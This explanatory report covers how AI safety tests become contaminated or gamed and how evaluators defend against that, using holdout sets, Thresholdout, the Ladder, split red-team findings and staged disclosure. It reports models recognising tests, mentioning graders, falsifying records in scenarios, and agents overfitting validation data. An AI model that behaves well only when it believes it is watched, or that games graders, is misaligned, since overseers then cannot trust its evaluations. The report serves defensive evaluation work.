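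Safety training makes the results harder to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 learned to be honest or learned to stop mentioning the grader. In the second case, training would have lowered measured test awareness without necessarily making o3 less aware of tests, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

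Forkast reported that Apollo found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, when it was reasoning at high effort. The figure is about twice o3's, but the two are not directly comparable because the models, the tests and probably the definitions differ. A rate that high is still a problem, because good behaviour in those samples may depend on the model believing it is being watched.

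Anthropic's system cards suggest that counting a model's remarks about tests isn't enough to measure its awareness of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions that it may be in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored better than its predecessor on this measure, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quoted this finding and predicted that later Opus models would get better at telling the difference and mention it less. For Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

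Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations for signs that it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of such findings, reports that Anthropic detected these signs in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Outside testers usually can't repeat this check because it requires the deepest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe.

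### Deliberate and accidental gaming

Few of these cases involve anyone trying to deceive. The problems in SWE-bench Verified came from public code that many developers use for training, so models could learn the answers without anyone deliberately adding the test to the data. OpenAI didn't teach o3 to look for graders. Meta did deliberately tune a model for the Arena's voters, but LMArena attributed the disagreement to different interpretations of its policy. Entering many private versions was also deliberate, but the site allowed it.

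A rule can deal with the deliberate cases fairly easily, for instance by requiring developers to submit the version they will release and disclose how many others they tried. It would do nothing about answers a model picked up by accident, since developers can't disclose contamination they haven't noticed. An inflated score misleads readers just as much when the developer is honest.

Developers have good reason to train on red-team findings, because fixing the flaws testers find is the purpose of red-teaming. Leaving a known jailbreak open to preserve a clean test would put users at risk. OpenAI reuses testers' prompts in the way Ahmad and colleagues describe, and it retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

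After the repair, a developer should still run the old prompts on every new version to check that known flaws have not returned, but the results can no longer show how many unknown flaws remain.

Repeated repair may also change what kind of misbehaviour survives. OpenAI notes that when it catches a model misbehaving in real use, the case becomes a new test, "subject to hill climbing", meaning that developers keep adjusting the model until its score improves. This will correct a model that misbehaves everywhere, but one that misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is watching gives developers no cases to turn into tests, so repeated repair could favour it. OpenAI presents this as a possibility and has not observed it. To guard against it, a developer would need tests that its models have neither trained on nor learned to recognise.

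## Ways to keep tests from being optimised against

A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, so most defences begin by keeping part of the test secret. SecureBio has published its practices for testing models for biological dangers, and six of them make its tests harder to optimise against.

| Practice | What it blocks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout set: tasks that SecureBio shares with nobody | Training on those tasks | The developer may record the tasks when SecureBio puts them to the model |
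| Regular comparison of scores on holdout tasks and other tasks | Passing off familiarity with the test as a real gain | A small gap may be luck |
| Canary strings in the test files, and searches for leaked tasks | Accidental training on a leaked file | Somebody may copy a question without its marker |
| Withheld solutions and scoring information | Training on the correct answers | The developer's own experts may work out the answers |
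| Summary scores only | Finding out which tasks the model failed and working on those alone | Many summary scores together can give answers away |
| Contractual ban on training | Training by a company that keeps its word | Outsiders can't see a breach |

The comparison shows whether the other practices have worked. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the holdout tasks, it has probably learned those particular tasks rather than the skill behind them. The two sets have to be equally hard, so an evaluator should divide the tasks at random. They also have to be large. Suppose the chat assistant refuses 95% of 200 shared requests and 90% of 100 holdout requests. A gap of five points or more would appear by chance about one time in ten, even if the developer had trained on neither set.

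When SecureBio gives a holdout task to a model running on the developer's servers, the developer could record the task, so it would no longer be secret in the next assessment. The draft European rules would let inspectors order a developer to switch off such logging. An evaluator without that power can retire each task after a few uses, but replacing it takes a biologist's time.

Evaluators haven't agreed on how much of a test to withhold. In its post on what evaluators should share, ISED warns that a developer can use the released part to generate many similar questions and train on those. ISED therefore argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the items, not just a few, to reduce the risk substantially. Training on similar questions can also raise the holdout score along with the shared one, which makes comparing the two less sensitive.

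SecureBio says its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a company breaks its contract. That is reassuring about dangerous material, but it doesn't mean SecureBio would notice if a company trained on its tests.

Evaluators can overfit to their own tests too. They often try many prompts and settings, and if they report the best result on the same items, part of that result will be luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five items, using 70–80% of the items to tune the method, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for a single final measurement. The published score of a 200-item test would then be based on only 40 to 60 items.

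### NIST's tests on blind data

The US standards institute NIST started a programme in July 2026 that keeps the whole test secret. In its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral host for two groups. Data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST scores them on the same data with the same metrics. Developers hand over their models instead of receiving the test, so they should have little chance to copy the questions.

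According to its *FAQs*, NIST treats both the submitted data and the submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. It publishes the scores on a leaderboard, with measures of uncertainty.

AITE doesn't yet test safety. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, in which models answer questions about images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), another has 10,000 on curating variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events. The programme started with results from a single model, and NIST warns against assuming that scores on so few tasks will carry over to new ones.

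Participation is voluntary, so a developer with a weak model can opt out. But the arrangement would suit safety tests well, because a government laboratory could contribute secret biology questions without showing them to any developer, and every participating model would be tested on the same questions.

### How scores give away hidden answers

Even a test that nobody leaks becomes less secret each time the evaluator reports a score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose a hidden test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator reports only the total score. A participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 sheets of random answers. By luck, about half score above 50%. The participant then answers each question with the majority answer from those sheets. This final sheet should score about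 71% on this test, but only 50% on a new one.

AI developers don't submit random answers, but they use the same kind of information when they keep whichever changes raised their scores. Computer scientists have designed two algorithms that limit what developers can learn from each score.

**Thresholdout.** Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from two sets of data. The developer can see all of one set, while only the algorithm can see the holdout set. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget, which is the number of times the algorithm may reveal a holdout score. For each version of a model, the algorithm then goes through these steps:

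1. It calculates the model's score on the shared set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between the two scores with the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it reports the shared score, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
4. If the difference is larger, it reports the holdout score with some noise added and reduces the budget by one.
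5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the assistant refuses 96% of the shared requests and 94% of the holdout requests. The algorithm will probably report 96%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. After more training, the assistant refuses 99% of the shared requests but only 80% of the holdout requests. The algorithm reports about 80%, so the developer learns that the apparent improvement was false. The noise keeps the developer from working out the result on any single holdout request. Only versions that reveal a gap use up the budget, so a careful developer can check very many versions.

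Dwork and colleagues tried this on artificial data with random labels, which no method could predict better than chance. Their simulated analyst used 10,000 holdout examples to help choose 500 variables out of 10,000, then checked the result on the same examples and measured an accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout controlling access to the holdout set, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true 50%. When 20 of the variables were informative, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good way to predict the labels.

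The threshold limits how precise the answers can be. If a model scores three points higher on the shared set because it has learned those items, the algorithm will often confirm the inflated score.

**The Ladder.** Blum and Hardt's algorithm needs only a hidden test set and a step size. Applied to failure rates, where lower is better, it works like this:

1. The developer submits a version, and the evaluator measures its failure rate on the hidden test.
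2. If that rate is lower than the best reported so far by more than the step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and reports it as the new best.
3. If not, the evaluator repeats the old best.

Suppose the step is two points and the best reported failure rate is 10%. Versions that fail 9.4% and 8.9% of the time both get the answer "10%". A version that fails 7.7% of the time gets "8%", and a later version must then fail less than 6% of the time to change the answer. The developer never sees small fluctuations, so it can't learn from them.

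The Ladder's benefit grows with the number of submissions. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, an attack on a leaderboard that reports every score can produce an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder keeps the error to around (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26.

A fixed step can be hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step itself, requiring each improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. They ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle's. The participants had not overfitted much, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

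Developers may not lose much if they see less detailed test results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents build models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In a separate trial, the researchers gave agents access to the validation data, the examples used to score their models, and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. The trial changed the instructions as well as the access, but it suggests that hiding the test items matters more than hiding the exact scores.

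### Where the algorithms fall short

The Ladder works less well if a developer enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt propose an alternative that ranks all submissions together and doesn't depend on knowing who sent them.

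Another difficulty is that safety reports usually give separate results for biology, cybersecurity and other risks. A model that sets no overall record may still set one for a particular combination of risks, so the developer gets feedback more often. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested this by attacking four collections of language-model tests. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it won on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When it saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95% of trials. They leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, an evaluator that reports a dozen categories after every round reveals much more than one that reports a single total.

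The guarantees also require a lot of data. Bertran and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and seven improvements, the margin of error on the last result is 4.7 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so with 100 items it would be about 33 points. Actual errors would usually be smaller than these worst-case margins. Still, few red teams have thousands of findings, so most need a simpler method.

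### Splitting the findings

A red team can withhold some of its findings from the developer and use them to test the fix. In an invented example, testers find 300 requests that get harmful answers from a chat assistant. They give the developer 200 of these, chosen at random, and withhold the other 100. After the developer makes the fix, the testers try all 300 again.

| | Given to the developer | Withheld |
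|---|---|---|
| Failures before the repair | 200 | 100 |
| Failures after the repair | 8 (4%) | 45 (45%) |

If the testers had given the developer every finding, both sides would have seen a failure rate of about 4% and thought the work was nearly finished. The withheld findings show that the repair fixed only a little over half of the similar failures the developer hadn't seen. With 100 withheld findings, the 95% confidence interval for the share still failing is about 36% to 55%, so the gap from 4% is far too large to be luck.

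The developer did more than teach the assistant to refuse 200 particular requests, because 55 of the withheld failures also disappeared. An honest but narrow repair would produce the same numbers, so the gap doesn't prove bad faith. If 6% of the withheld failures had remained, the repair would probably have worked on most failures of these kinds. The 45% isn't the assistant's failure rate across all requests, because the red team chose requests that had already made it fail.

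That choice also makes the repair look better than it is, because some of the 300 would have failed on a second try anyway. The testers should rerun the withheld requests on the old version as well. If only 80 of the 100 still work on the old version, the repair reduced the number of working requests from 80 to 45, not from 100.

If testers choose at random which findings to withhold from the developer, different wordings of the same trick end up in both the shared and withheld groups. Testers can then use the withheld ones to check whether the developer fixed the trick or only some of its wordings. To find out whether the fix also helps against unfamiliar tricks, they have to withhold whole families of tricks, such as every finding that uses role-play.

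Each withheld finding works as a clean test only once. The developer needs the remaining 45 findings to continue the repair, and after that the red team has to find new failures for the next round.

### New testers, surprise tests and training records

A red team that returns every year tends to reuse its favourite methods, and the developer learns to defend against them. Bringing in new testers makes this much harder. But if the new team finds fewer failures, the assistant may have improved or the team may be weaker. The developer can find out which by having the new testers also attack the previous version of the assistant, or by replacing only half of the team at a time. Rotation doesn't help if all the teams start from the same published jailbreaks, or if so few firms do this work that the same people keep coming back.

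Testing at unannounced times stops a developer from preparing a special version or picking a favourable date. Evaluators can buy an ordinary account and test the product that customers get, then compare the results with those from the official test. This would reveal a difference like the one between Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4 and its public release. But the developer may recognise the evaluators' accounts or the pattern of their requests. Before a release, outsiders can't surprise the developer because it has to give them access, although embedded evaluators could be free to choose the day.

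The most direct way to check whether a developer has obeyed a ban on training against the tests is to inspect its training data and records. An inspector can search the data for canary strings, test questions and close paraphrases. She can also check whether the developer turned red-team findings into training exercises, and count how many versions it tested before choosing one. Apollo will examine OpenAI's training data to judge whether it gave models an incentive for subversion, and could look for test material at the same time. Such a search can miss thoroughly rewritten questions. It also depends on the developer showing all the data, and there is far too much of it for people to read.

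### When the model recognises the test

None of these measures prevents a model from recognising that it is in a test. A new tester may still ask questions that sound like test questions, and an unannounced test may still contain an invented company with implausibly convenient files. Keeping alignment scenarios out of training does not prevent recognition either, since OpenAI's o3 became better at recognising alignment tests during training that included no such scenarios.

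Comparing results on shared and holdout items can be badly misleading if the assistant behaves well whenever a request looks like a test. Both sets look like tests, so the assistant will do equally well on each, and the evaluator will conclude that nobody has optimised against them. Thresholdout would confirm the high score, and splitting the findings would make the repair look thorough.

The International Network advises evaluators to report, alongside the results, any test awareness that appears in a model's visible reasoning. It acknowledges that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

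Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations and files. They can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. If the assistant breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 real tasks but in none of 10,000 similar test tasks, the tests are probably missing something. Access to these records is therefore a stronger defence than another secret set of questions, at least for behaviour that the records capture.

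### Secrecy gets in the way of repair

A developer that hears only "the assistant failed 15% of our tests" knows it has a problem but not what to fix. It needs the request, the assistant's answer and an explanation of the harm, and users remain exposed until it gets these details.

This conflict matters much less for tests of dangerous abilities. When SecureBio measures how much a model knows about biology, the developer mainly has to decide how strong its safeguards should be, and the total score may be enough for that. SecureBio can keep its test questions secret for years with little loss of safety. Tests of safeguards are different because the developer has to repair each serious failure.

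Testers of safeguards can withhold findings for a short time. In the invented example, they could keep the 100 findings, retest them before the release, and then hand over those that still work. If the public can already use the product, they should report severe failures immediately, because a cleaner measurement doesn't justify leaving users in danger. Early reporting does make the two groups slightly less comparable, since the developer sees the worst failures first.

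### Secrecy also gets in the way of checking

Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. OpenAI found that many problems in the public coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rejected correct answers, and other researchers could examine the same problems. A private biology test might also have errors in its answer key, but readers would have to trust the evaluator to find them. They also couldn't tell whether the evaluator had chosen unusually easy or difficult questions.

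SecureBio plans to disclose which of its tests it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. Readers would then know how much they are taking on trust, but they still couldn't check the private questions. ISED's post recommends that evaluators who can't release a dataset explain how they created and validated it, and possibly publish artificial examples. A second evaluator could also check the real items under a confidentiality agreement.

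The post argues that the "default posture should be to maximize transparency", so that readers can interpret results, use them in decisions, judge how good the tests were and repeat them where possible. Openness also lets other researchers find flaws in a test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the post, names the Canadian AI Safety Institute as its author and describes it as "a case for maximum transparency".

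Yet the same post recommends that evaluators withhold dangerous datasets, details of successful attacks, and enough test items to prevent contamination. For a biological red team, that could mean withholding most of the raw material. The post is most convincing about methods, model versions, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, which evaluators can usually publish without revealing any test questions.

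### Staged disclosure

ISED's post suggests giving different amounts of detail to developers, trusted bodies and the public. This is a sensible compromise, because each group needs the results for a different purpose. The timing can also differ between groups. The 300 findings from the invented example could be shared as follows.

| Recipient | Before the retest | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full details of the 200 findings, plus any severe failure in the live product | Full details of the withheld findings that still work |
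| Trusted body, such as a government institute | All 300 findings and the method of splitting them | The complete results, including the rerun on the old version |
| Public | The plan for the test, without the attacks | The 4% and 45% results, the number of findings in each group, the versions tested and the limits of the test |

The trusted body could confirm that the testers split the findings at random and didn't save the hardest ones for the withheld group. It would need people who can judge the findings and a secure place to keep them, and it must not pass the withheld findings to the developer early. Before the repair begins, the testers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone who later sees the file could use the code to check that nobody had changed it.

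The evaluator should make these decisions, within limits agreed beforehand, because a developer could use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. The decisions will also need regular review. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on exchanges between government institutes, stresses that the factors behind them change over time. Once the developer has fixed a flaw and the attack no longer works on other companies' models, there is much less reason to keep the finding secret. The testers can then publish it, unless it contains dangerous information, and let other researchers check the grading.
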